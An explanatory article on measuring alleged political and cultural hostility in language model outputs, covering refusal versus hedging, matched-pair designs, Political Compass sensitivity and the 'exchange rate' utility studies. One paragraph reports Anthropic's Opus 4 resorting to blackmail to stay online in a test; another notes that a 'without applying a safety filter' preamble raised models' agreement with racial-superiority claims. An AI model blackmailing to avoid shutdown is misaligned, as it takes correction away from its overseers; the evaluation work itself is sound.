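# Measuring political and cultural hostility in language model outputs, and telling it apart from refusal and hedging

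## The claim, the basic terms, and what would count as hostility

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to reply to requests. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. Researchers have measured the political lean of these replies since at least 2023. Critics, most of them on the American right, have since made the sharper accusation that training leaves the models hostile to the society that built them. To test this, an evaluator has to define what would count as hostility in a text and distinguish it from refusals, cautious qualifications and ordinary political opinions, which can produce similar scores.

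### Who makes the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that, by default and without any push from the user, a model values the people of its own country below other people, judges that country more severely than others for the same acts, and helps its defenders less well than its detractors. In this version, the pattern recurs across companies and topics, so one bad prompt or product cannot explain it, and developers caused it through training choices that the public cannot see.

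No single proponent makes the whole claim. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Claude's developer Anthropic, came closest in tone. On 12 February 2026 he wrote to Anthropic, "Your AI hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men," in a post covered by Fox Business in *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. *AI Transparency* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, presents the policy version. Its evidence includes a set of 11 political orientation tests on which 23 of 24 models leaned left. The makers of the other model had tuned it to the right. The institute wants Congress to make developers publish the values they train for.

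Arctotherium (2025), a writer republished by the magazine Pirate Wires, cited the "exchange rate" finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. Arctotherium warned that military analysts who consult a model without knowing its preferences could end up putting Pakistani lives ahead of American ones. The Substack writer Tree of Woe ran similar life-and-death choices on ChatGPT and concluded that such models amplify the resentments of a collapsing civilisation. The same post records that a commenter failed to replicate the result, because most models refused to answer and GPT-4o, given an identical prompt, picked option "a" regardless of which person was listed there.

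In July 2025 President Trump turned the complaint into procurement policy. Under the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that a General Services Administration contract clause, mandatory since 19 October 2026, drops most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording but keeps a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that, in a memo dated 20 October, the Pentagon called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract templates.

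Trump gave three examples in the order, and they are different kinds of fault that would each need their own test. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which is a factual error. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races, which is a one-sided refusal. A third produced the claim that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which is a position on a moral question. Only the first example concerns the United States as a country, because the altered figures included the Founding Fathers.

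### The stages of training, and where critics place the fault

A developer trains a model in stages, and critics disagree about which stage causes the hostility. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of websites, books and encyclopedias. The result is a base model, which can continue a patriotic speech or an anti-American pamphlet with much the same fluency but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and it includes instruction tuning and preference training. Instruction tuning comes first and trains the model on examples of requests paired with good replies. In preference training, people or other models compare several replies to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred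 kind of reply more likely.

Large developers also write rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and can use them to produce or grade training examples. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), for instance, OpenAI commits to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". A system prompt, by contrast, is text that the developer or a business customer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It changes the output immediately without changing the weights. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over a July weekend xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and that Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the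 material it draws on probably also contributed.

The America First Policy Institute blames editorial bias in sources such as Wikipedia, the foreign workers and college students who rate replies for subcontractors, and hidden system prompts. Tree of Woe considers fine-tuning and Anthropic's constitution more likely causes than the training data, arguing that progressive ideas about identity are recent and local, and that there is far more older writing on race, sex and religion. The writer calls this conjecture.

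The argument from the volume of traditional writing is weaker than it looks. Ars Technica (2026), in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, describes a different fault, in which Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to stay online in a test scenario. Anthropic traced this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Such stories must be a tiny share of a model's training text. If Anthropic is right, a small genre can shape a model's behaviour when it bears closely on the situation at hand.

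### Terms for what a response does

Suppose an evaluator asks an American-built model whether the United States was right to invade Iraq in 2003. The replies that follow are fictional.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether a war was right, and it replies, "No. The weapons that justified the war did not exist." The reply's stance is its position on the question, which the evaluator can score on a stated scale, for example from −2 for "clearly wrong" to +2 for "clearly right". The reply also shows engagement, which means only that the model took a position or did the requested task. The reply "Yes, it removed a brutal dictator" shows the same engagement but the opposite stance.

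A refusal is a response that does not do what the user asked, such as "I can't discuss the rights and wrongs of military action." Evaluators differ on which responses count as refusals. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, distinguish refusal from what they call avoidance, a reply that supplies something related without answering, such as "The invasion began in March 2003."

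A hedge is a qualification, disclaimer or caveat attached to a response that still does the task. "On balance no, although historians still dispute what the intelligence agencies knew" contains a hedge but still takes a stance, perhaps at −1. A balanced answer sets out several sides and chooses none, as in "Supporters point to the fall of Saddam Hussein, opponents to the death toll and the missing weapons." Some researchers count a balanced answer as a refusal because the user asked for a verdict, while others count it as a good reply. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

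A response can also use premise rejection, disputing the facts or the scenario instead of working within it, as in "There was no invasion. Coalition forces enforced existing UN resolutions." Such a reply declines the question but also reveals a view. For this reason, *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models judge international conflicts, labels refusals and rejected premises separately. It counts either one as unequal treatment when it occurs for only one of two countries, and it also reports scores for the pairs in which neither occurs.

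Counting critical replies without separating out refusals can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about American wars and gets 60 critical verdicts and 40 favourable ones. For 100 matching questions about another country's wars, the model refuses 60 times, criticises 30 times and approves 10 times. Over all replies, the model has criticised the United States twice as often, which suggests hostility to America. But among the replies that reach a verdict, 60% go against the United States and 75% against the other country, which suggests the reverse. Only a systematic difference in the stance itself is viewpoint-level bias. The difference in willingness to answer may also matter a good deal to users, but it is a separate fault with different causes.

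### What a test can measure

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. "Hostility" also needs to be broken down before its meaning is clear. The philosopher Roger Scruton coined the word oikophobia for "the felt need to denigrate the customs, culture and institutions" of one's own society. *Western Self-Contempt* (Beckeld, 2022) traces this habit from ancient Greece to the United States. An evaluator can observe whether a language model's outputs treat the model's own society worse than another society in similar circumstances, but not whether the model has a felt need to denigrate it. There are at least five places to look for this unequal treatment.

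The starkest form of hostility toward a country or group is valuing its people less than others. To measure this, the evaluator asks the model to make many choices between outcomes for people of different countries or groups, then uses those choices to work out how many lives in one group the model trades for one life in another. The ratio is 1 if the model values them equally.

Harsher judgement of the same conduct is closer to what most people mean by hostility. To test for it, the evaluator writes a matched pair of requests, identical except for the country named, and compares the verdicts. Abboud and colleagues do this with invented scenarios, such as war crimes and acts of aggression, in which two countries swap the roles of aggressor and target. A language model acting as judge then scores each pair of responses from 0 to 3 on five kinds of unequal treatment: loaded wording, the seriousness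 given to the harm, the depth of argument, the legal standard applied and the assignment of responsibility. The total, from 0 to 15, measures how unequal the treatment is but not which country it favours, so a high total could reflect consistent favour towards the home country. Because a test of hostility needs both, the judge also names the country that each inconsistency favours.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) measures judgement differently. In one experiment, the model sees a neutral position and one country's position on an event, and has to mark the country's position either as correct or as incorrect or misleading. Each country's score is the share of its positions marked correct. The measure is simple, but a country may score higher because its government had the better case more often, rather than because the model favours it.

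Readier criticism or mockery means that the model will write a satirical poem or a hostile pamphlet about the home country's leader more often than about a foreign leader. The difference may come entirely from refusals, as in the Oversight Board study reported in AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), where Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump but declined to write one against China's leader.

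A model can give a society's defenders lower-quality help than its critics without refusing either. It may agree to write both the case for American institutions and the case against them, but produce a thin page for the first and a detailed, well-sourced one for the second. Even-handedness means giving both requests help of equal depth and quality. According to MediaPost, OpenAI's list of bias types includes "asymmetric coverage", which is close to a lack of even-handedness, along with personal opinion, emotional escalation, political refusals and replies that invalidate the user.

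Finally, a model can show hostility through derogatory language. Abboud and colleagues give the example of a model that describes the same military conduct as a "security operation" for one country and an "invasion" for another. An evaluator can count slurs, contemptuous adjectives and loaded nouns per thousand words. Direct quotations and requested insults must be excluded first, since an insult written on request is evidence of obedience rather than hostility.

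For each of these the basic calculation has the same shape. Let *h* be a score that rises as treatment gets worse. Then the gap is

Δ = mean *h*(own society) − mean *h*(comparator),

where the comparator is the country, group or viewpoint that serves as the yardstick. (For valuation, the logarithm of the ratio does the same job.) The five gaps need not agree. A model could write mockery of America on demand and still defend American conduct better than anyone else's, so a single "hostility score" that averages them would hide what the evaluator wanted to know.

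### Left lean, dissent and deserved criticism

Most of the evidence that critics cite concerns a left lean, and much of it is sound evidence of one. Hindi (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that, in a mid-2026 Washington Post test, ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments while Gemini offered both sides. But tens of millions of Americans favour higher taxes or legal abortion, so a model that favours them is taking one side of an argument within American society. Hostility to the society as a whole would have to appear in how the model treats Americans compared with foreigners, or American acts compared with identical foreign ones.

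Critics would reply that some doctrines indict the country itself, including critical race theory and systemic racism, which the order names. On this view, a model that explains every American institution through systemic racism is doing more than taking a side on tax policy. That is a fair point, and an evaluator can test it by asking the model to explain caste in India or household registration in China, then checking whether the answers emphasize systemic injustice as much as those about the United States do. If they do, the model is applying a general theory about societies, but if the theory appears only in answers about the United States, that would support the critics.

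Domestic dissent is similarly hard to classify. Beckeld regards oikophobia as a sign of decline, but he doesn't regard all self-criticism that way. According to the National Association of Scholars' *Does the West Hate Itself?*, he most favours the stage at which a civilisation has outgrown tribalism and learned to criticise itself without sliding into contempt. American courts and presidents have called the internment of Japanese Americans unjust. A similar judgment in an American-built model's output would count as hostile only if it were harsher than the same model's judgment of a comparable internment elsewhere.

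### Which society, and compared with whom

The proponents do not agree on whose society is at issue. Musk lists demographic groups, including the Chinese, who are not Anthropic's own society. Tree of Woe means Western civilisation, and the America First Policy Institute means Americans. These targets differ enough that a model could undervalue white people as a group and still treat the United States fairly. Test designers therefore have to specify which society they mean, and the natural default is the developer's country.

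Under that default, if training makes models hostile to whoever built them, a Chinese-built model should be hostile to China. If Chinese-built and American-built models are both hostile to America, the more likely cause is something they share, such as English-language web text, and "hostility to one's own society" is the wrong description. Buyl and colleagues found that a model's ideology tends to align with its region of origin, according to Discover Magazine's *AI systems reflect the ideology of their creators*. Western models were more supportive of human rights and peace, and non-Western models were more supportive of economic control and law and order. This is some evidence against self-hostility, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can support a region's professed values and still treat its governments or people unfairly.

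The choice of comparison country matters as much. The United States differs from Nigeria in wealth, power and the amount written about it, and from China in speech law as well. Any real pair also has a history. To control for these differences, Abboud and colleagues test pairs without recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and invented pairs, such as Estrygon and Barataria, alongside pairs such as Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. All scenarios are set in the future and use generic place names. Two long replies always differ somewhat, so the relevant measure is how much more uneven the replies become when the countries are real rivals. An evaluator of hostility could use the same design, with several comparison countries and a signed score.

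### Rival baselines

Researchers have proposed several baselines for measuring a gap. When Anthropic published its even-handedness scores, it conceded that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*.

Matched pairs use equal treatment as their baseline, meaning that similar cases should get similar replies. Researchers can apply this baseline without deciding where the political centre lies, but they must judge whether the cases are similar. This is easy for invented countries and hard for real parties, which have track records.

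Public opinion was an early alternative. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (Stanford HAI, 2023) describes a tool that measures how closely a model's answers match the public's. This is a problematic standard for hostility because Americans, Germans and Iranians will give different average opinions of the United States, and someone has to choose which public to use. A majority can also be wrong about a fact.

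Factual accuracy, the first principle in Trump's order, avoids that problem. But accuracy doesn't determine whether a country should apologise for a war, and it can conflict with the order's second principle, neutrality, whenever the facts help one side.

One way to measure slant is to ask readers whether they perceive it. In a study described by Stanford GSB, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and their colleague Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the replies. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left. These ratings are good evidence of how users perceive the replies, but weaker evidence about the replies themselves, because a reader can see slant in a plain statement of fact.

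Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object to two habits in this literature. Researchers often measure a model's distance from the zero point of a political test, or from the spread of public opinion, although nobody has argued that either is neutral. Their own definition starts from approval. For a reply *y*, let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the approval it gets from the two sides of an issue, each between 0 and 1. Keep only the replies on the Pareto frontier *P*, those for which no other reply pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral reply is then

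*y*\* = argmin over *y* in *P* of |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|,

the one on the frontier with the most even approval. The frontier does real work here. A curt refusal might annoy both sides equally, which makes the difference zero, but a better reply would please both sides more and so the refusal drops out.

Stray and colleagues tested replies on 20 divisive issues with 7,434 American participants. The neutral reply was most often one that gave each side a short paragraph, and its average approval differed by less than 5% between the two sides. Its approval was less than 10% below that of a reply written wholly from the participant's own side. Default replies from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals, but Grok's did not. The study measured neutrality only between Americans. Anyone using the method to measure hostility towards America would have to decide who the two sides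 are and recruit some participants abroad.

Another option is to write down the standard and have a model apply it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) does this for encyclopedia articles, using eight requirements that include proportionate coverage of significant views, separation of fact from opinion, no exaggeration of fringe views and no judgemental language. The researchers then removed the definition from the prompt and had 100 pairs of articles rated again. The new ratings matched the originals exactly in 86.25% of cases, and 95.8% did not flip between positive and negative. So the models were mostly applying a notion of neutrality they already had. A written definition helps readers understand the score, but a new definition may not change how a model rates the articles.

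### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is unattainable, both in principle and for technical reasons. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The middle of the spectrum is itself a political position, and inaction tends to favour the stronger side. Neutrality also cannot be verified, whether it is judged by its future consequences, which are uncertain, or by intent, which nobody can fully know. The technical reasons are that people with views write and select the training data, and that a model's output is partly random, so a system that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

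They add that neutrality may not always be desirable, because people may prefer a model with opinions and the quality of information may differ between political sides. But they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, and list eight practical ways to approximate it. A model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. A whole system can give every user the same answer, adapt to each user's politics or publish its leanings, and a market can offer models that differ. Every option has drawbacks. They rate refusal as safe, clear and fair but of little use to the user, while presenting all reasonable views is useful and fair but can overload the reader and make weak positions seem more credible than they are. They also warn that a model that refuses in only one political direction becomes biased as a system, even if each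 refusal looks neutral.

The impossibility argument is only a limited objection to a test of hostility. It shows that there is no fixed zero point from which to measure a single reply. A matched pair does not need one because it compares two treatments with each other, much as one can tell that two weights differ without a calibrated scale. The argument still applies to the choice of comparator and the judgement that the two cases are alike. The evaluator should state both, since they are open to dispute.

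### When accuracy looks like bias

In letters urging AI companies to fight Trump's order, Senator Edward Markey wrote that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives". Axios reports that several studies support the general point that factually accurate models can appear biased when the facts on a contested question favor one side. Accurate models could also appear biased against a country. For example, the United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, and a model that mentions this in a history of nuclear weapons is not showing hostility.

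The objection holds for any count of critical statements about real events, but not for every test. When the country names are swapped in an invented scenario, the stated facts stay the same, so they cannot favour either side. A model may still infer intent from an ambiguous act because of what it has learned about a country's record, so the scenarios should state intent outright. The objection also doesn't apply to tests of how a model values lives, because no fact about Americans makes an American life worth less.

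For real events, an evaluator can examine a model's factual errors instead of its criticisms. Unbiased errors should go in both directions. If a model's false statements about the United States are mostly damaging and its false statements about the comparison country are mostly flattering, the difference can't be defended as accurate reporting. A reply can also mislead by leaving facts out, even if every sentence in it is true. To check for this, an evaluator can ask for the same kind of summary of both countries and compare which well-documented facts, favorable and unfavorable, each summary omits.

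### Six explanations for one gap

An American-built model might write a mocking poem about the American president in 90 of 100 attempts, but about the leader of a comparison country in only 40 of 100. Hostility to America would produce that gap, but so would at least five other causes, and several can operate at once. The reason a model gives for refusing is at most a clue, because it may not be what caused the refusal. Researchers can separate the explanations by changing the request and seeing which predictions hold.

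| Explanation | How it would produce the gap | What else the evaluator should find |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Training favoured positions that are harder on the United States | The gap persists where the model does both tasks: harsher verdicts on identical invented conduct, weaker defences of America, warmer praise for the other leader |
| Caution about harm | Training discourages text that might demean a nationality or endanger the user | The gap grows with the cruelty of the request and nearly vanishes for mild criticism of policy; the model also declines to mock vulnerable groups of Americans |
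| Legal caution | Some countries punish insults to their leaders | The gap follows the law: wide for countries with such statutes, narrow for those with American-style protection of speech, whatever their politics |
| Lack of knowledge | The training text contains much less about the other leader | Poems about that leader are vague or wrong, and so is the praise; a page of facts in the prompt narrows the gap |
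| Rule against opinions | A developer's rule discourages political opinions, and the model applies it unevenly | Requests to praise the other leader fail about as often as requests to mock; an instruction that permits opinion, or a clearly fictional speaker, narrows the gap |
| Wording | A title, a phrase or the order of options triggers a different reply | The gap shrinks, vanishes or changes sign when the evaluator rephrases the request, reorders it or translates it |

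## Forced-choice tests and the values they seem to reveal

Much of the best-known evidence about the politics of language models comes from forced-choice tests, in which a model must pick from a fixed list of options, often with no neutral one. Evaluators using this format don't have to classify refusals and hedges, because every reply becomes a number. But a model with no settled view also gets a number, and details of the format can determine that number.

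### How a questionnaire produces a position

Researchers usually use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that dates from 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and one for libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers give a model the propositions one at a time. They either ask it to reply with the letter of an answer or, if they can run the model themselves, read the probability it assigns to each of the four letters.

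The second method can turn indecision into a position. Suppose a model would open its reply to a proposition about taxes with a disclaimer 98% of the time and with one of the four answer letters 2% of the time. That 2% is made up of 1.2 percentage points for "agree", 0.4 for "disagree" and 0.2 for each of the two strong answers. The evaluator discards everything except the four letters and rescales them to add up to 100%. "Agree" now has 60%, so the evaluator records the model as a moderate supporter of the proposition. These numbers are invented, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) rescales in this way. Telling a model that writes its own reply to answer with only a letter has much the same effect.

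According to *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that small changes in phrasing could move a model's answers by more than the differences between the preferences under study. Khan and her co-authors gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of the option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, one standard deviation of the differences between the human answers of 15 countries.

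### Three hundred versions of one test

Debevc and colleagues studied how much a model's Political Compass score depends on how the test is presented. They tested eight models from two families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages. For each model and setting, they sampled 300 configurations that varied the language, introductory text, instruction phrasing, answer symbols and option order, among other things.

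They also worked out how the quiz computes its scores, by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the website. Only 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate and 43 the social one, while one affects neither. Knowing the scoring rule, they could calculate what a model would score if it ignored the propositions. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about (0.0, +4.36), which looks like a substantial authoritarian lean.

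To cancel this effect, the researchers reversed the order of the answers, the order of the symbols, and both, then averaged the results. A model that chooses only by position or symbol then scores (0, 0), which makes it look centrist even though it isn't engaging with the propositions. The researchers therefore counted the percentage of propositions each model answered in the libertarian-left direction, where chance is 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both axes, so its apparent centrism was noise. The largest Gemma model scored 71% on economic propositions and 70% on social ones, and the largest Qwen model scored 67% and 69%.

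The larger models' answers therefore do consistently lean left-libertarian, but the size of the lean is less certain. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and an introductory text telling the model to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter" had a much bigger effect. When the models wrote out an answer before choosing, that text raised their expected agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale, and with a claim about the efficiency of one-party states by 1.22. An evaluator who used only that wording would report a far more authoritarian model, although the wording mostly changed the model's tendency to go along with the prompt.

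Even a perfectly stable score would be a poor measure of hostility, because the quiz has no comparison country. The exchange rates are a more direct test.

### From pairwise choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices are consistent enough to fit a single scale of value. They described two states of the world and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In the nationality experiment, each option was some number of people from one country being saved from terminal illness. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the question, usually ten times, to calculate the percentage of answers that favored each option.

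From these percentages they estimated the utility of each outcome, a number for how strongly the model's choices favour it. They used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that utility varies a little each time the question comes up. For an outcome *x*, it follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and standard deviation σ(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

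where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1.5 and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives about 86%. A program adjusts all the means and deviations until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

This produces separate utilities for saving 10 Americans, 100 Americans and so on. To compare countries, the researchers fitted a curve to each country's points:

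U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Here *N* is the number of lives, *b* is the utility of saving one life (because ln 1 = 0), and *a* is how quickly utility rises with the number. The exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that has the same utility as a given number from another. Setting the two curves equal and solving for *N*₁ gives

*N*₁ = exp( [*a*₂ ln *N*₂ + *b*₂ − *b*₁] / *a*₁ ).

GPT-4o's answers ranked American lives last among 11 nationalities, behind, from most to least valued, those of Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The researchers put the exchange rate at roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The better-known figure of 20 American lives for one Nigerian life is Arctotherium's reading of the chart of these results. In the revised version of *Utility Engineering* (2025), a similar experiment on religion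 gave a rate of about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life.

The ranking fits the critics' claim that an American-built model puts American lives at the bottom, but it also runs roughly from the poorest of the 11 countries to the richest, with Germany and Britain next to the United States. A general tendency to favour people in poor countries would produce the same list without any particular view of America. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by comparing Americans with people from countries that are about as rich, such as Switzerland or Norway.

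### One conversion, worked through

As an invented example, suppose the fitted curves are U(*N*) = 0.5 ln *N* − 1.0 for American lives and U(*N*) = 0.5 ln *N* + 0.5 for Nigerian lives. One Nigerian life has a utility of 0.5. The number of American lives with the same utility satisfies 0.5 ln *N* − 1.0 = 0.5, so ln *N* = 3 and *N* ≈ 20.

Small changes in the curves change the rate considerably. If the gap between the two intercepts is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the rate falls to 11 to one, and if it is 1.8, the rate rises to 37 to one. If the gap stays at 1.5 but the slope of the American curve is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the rate for one Nigerian life is 43 to one. Because the slopes now differ, the rate also varies with the number of lives. Matching 100 Nigerian lives would take about 13,400 American ones, or 134 to one.

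This happens because the formula divides any error in the utilities by the slope and then exponentiates the result, so a flat curve turns a modest gap into an enormous ratio. An evaluator should expect a flat curve when a model's choices depend little on the number of people at stake. If those choices barely change between 10 and 1,000 people, and the country serves as a tie-breaker, the method's result will imply that the model would sacrifice vast numbers of one nationality to save a few of another.

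*Utility Engineering* reports that the curves matched the estimated utilities very closely, and it excludes any country or group whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05. That threshold still allows a typical error of about 0.22. If the whole American curve in the invented example were off by that much, the rate could be between 13 and 31. The direction of the preference would stay the same, but the ratio is too imprecise to quote as a measurement.

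### The October 2025 update

Arctotherium reran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models in October 2025 and extended it to race, sex and immigration status. The most striking results were for race, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving white people from terminal illness was worth one-eighth as much as saving black people and one-eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. GPT-5's choices gave the other racial groups almost equal value but white people one-twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results were nearly the same as GPT-5's.

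All the models favored saving women over men, though to very different degrees. GPT-5 Mini weighted women's lives 4.35 times as heavily as men's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 1.5 times. Only Grok 4 Fast weighted lives roughly equally across both race and sex. Arctotherium believes xAI did this on purpose and has urged the company to publish its method.

The comparison closest to a test of nationality was between native-born Americans and immigrants. GPT-5's choices gave most kinds of immigrants two to three times the value of native-born Americans, and Claude Haiku 4.5's gave undocumented immigrants more than 40 times the value. The choices of DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, gave native-born Americans 4.33 times the value of skilled immigrants. However, DeepSeek's results on race were almost indistinguishable from GPT-5's. This suggests that the racial results come from a source the two models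 share rather than from hostility towards one's own society.

The update's results also show that the test at least partly measures the connotations of phrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first on the immigration list and "illegal aliens", which describes the same people, second from last, above only agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). GPT-5 valued "undocumented immigrants" about as highly as legal immigrants, but "illegal aliens" only about one-eleventh as much. Connotation could affect the racial results as well, if the word "white" appears in training text mostly in discussions of privilege or racism. An evaluator could check this by describing the same people in other ways, for instance as Americans of German descent.

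### What the question leaves open

Critics of the original study argued that the models might not be answering the question the researchers had in mind. One critic reran the released code and offered GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, a choice between $30 and saving one Muslim from terminal illness. It chose the money with 68% probability, but when the critic reversed the order of the options, it chose to save the person with more than 99.9% probability. When the critic asked why it had chosen the money, it described the benefit of having $30 without mentioning that the sick person would die as a result.

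The prompt has the model choose which "state of the world" it would prefer, which could mean choosing the more welcome of two pieces of news, so the critic rewrote it to spell out the consequences. The original options were 600 Christians saved or 500 Muslims saved. The new ones were a world where 600 Christians live and 500 Muslims die, or a world where the 500 Muslims live and the 600 Christians die. With the new wording, GPT-4o-mini picked the life in the $30 case more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller but did not disappear.

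The study's first author replied that when he ran the $30 case, the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. He added that money ranked near the bottom overall, so it could not have distorted the comparisons between countries. He also said that the team had meant each item as a piece of news and wanted the model to compare the states of the world the items implied. A version that described the patients as people "who would otherwise die" gave similar magnitudes. He was not surprised that spelling out the deaths led to different utilities, because in his view it describes different states of the world. He agreed that the team should have been clearer about whether one option excluded the other.

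This argument supports the measurement but weakens the headline claim. If the prompt measures which news is more welcome, then a rate of 20 to one doesn't mean that the model would let 20 Americans die to save one Nigerian. A model might rank the American news lower for reasons unrelated to the patients' worth, for example because Americans already have better access to treatment. And if the ratio depends on whether the prompt mentions the people who die, it is a poor guide to decisions in which those deaths would be obvious.

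### Adding a neutral option

Khan and colleagues tested whether the unequal values had a simpler explanation, that the model had no way to express equality. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions, three times over. In one condition it could choose from four answers, each favouring one side. The other condition added a fifth answer, "No preference". GPT-4o showed a clear hierarchy of countries when it had four answers, much as in the original study, but chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons when it had five.

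That number makes the test look more conclusive than it is. Khan and her co-authors averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates, and they tested only one model on one topic. "No preference" is also the answer that a developer would train a model to give about human lives, whatever its other tendencies. Mazeika's team had already noted that GPT-4o might deny any preference if asked outright. Economists use forced choice on people because it can bring out weak preferences that a polite answer would hide. The results with a neutral option do rule out a strong preference that GPT-4o expresses whenever it gets the chance.

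The work on option order in *Utility Engineering* suggests the same thing. Models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome is listed there, as the commenter on Tree of Woe's post also found. *Utility Engineering* interprets this as a way to express indifference when there is no neutral option. In uncertain cases, GPT-4o often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders cancels this bias. If GPT-4o picks "A" 95% of the time when the Nigerians are listed first and 85% of the time when the Americans are, it chooses the Nigerians 95% and 15% of the time, or 55% on average. The researchers found that this averaging made the estimated utilities better at predicting held-out choices, which supports their interpretation.

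But the same example shows that even a weak preference enters the calculation. The letter affects the answer far more than the country does, yet the remaining 55% still counts as a preference for Nigerians. Combined with a flat curve, this slight preference can produce a dramatic exchange rate. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw percentages for each order alongside any ratio.

### Reasoning, and the surrounding task

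The first author also reported that exchange rates move much closer to one when a model reasons before it answers. He compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people and accepted that a model has no single utility function. This finding weakens the practical warning that Arctotherium drew from the study, since a model advising on a medical or military decision would probably reason first. The quick answers still matter because many commercial systems classify or rank items without written reasoning.

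Using reasoning to correct these tests can also shift their results. Debevc and colleagues found that Qwen's reasoning mode gave more consistent Political Compass scores but moved them 0.33 points to the economic left, although the two modes also differed in other settings. In a hiring test, Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons first changed the ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

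A 2026 retest, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues), went further by varying the task in which the choice arises. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes, such as preventing one death or adding one year of life in one of seven world regions. They made each choice either with no stated task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and could reason at some length before answering.

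The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yet 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other and compared this ratio across the five tasks. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The extreme cases, some above 100, mean little because the ratio becomes very large when a utility is close to zero. These ratios compare utilities rather than numbers of lives, so they don't translate directly into the rates for GPT-4o.

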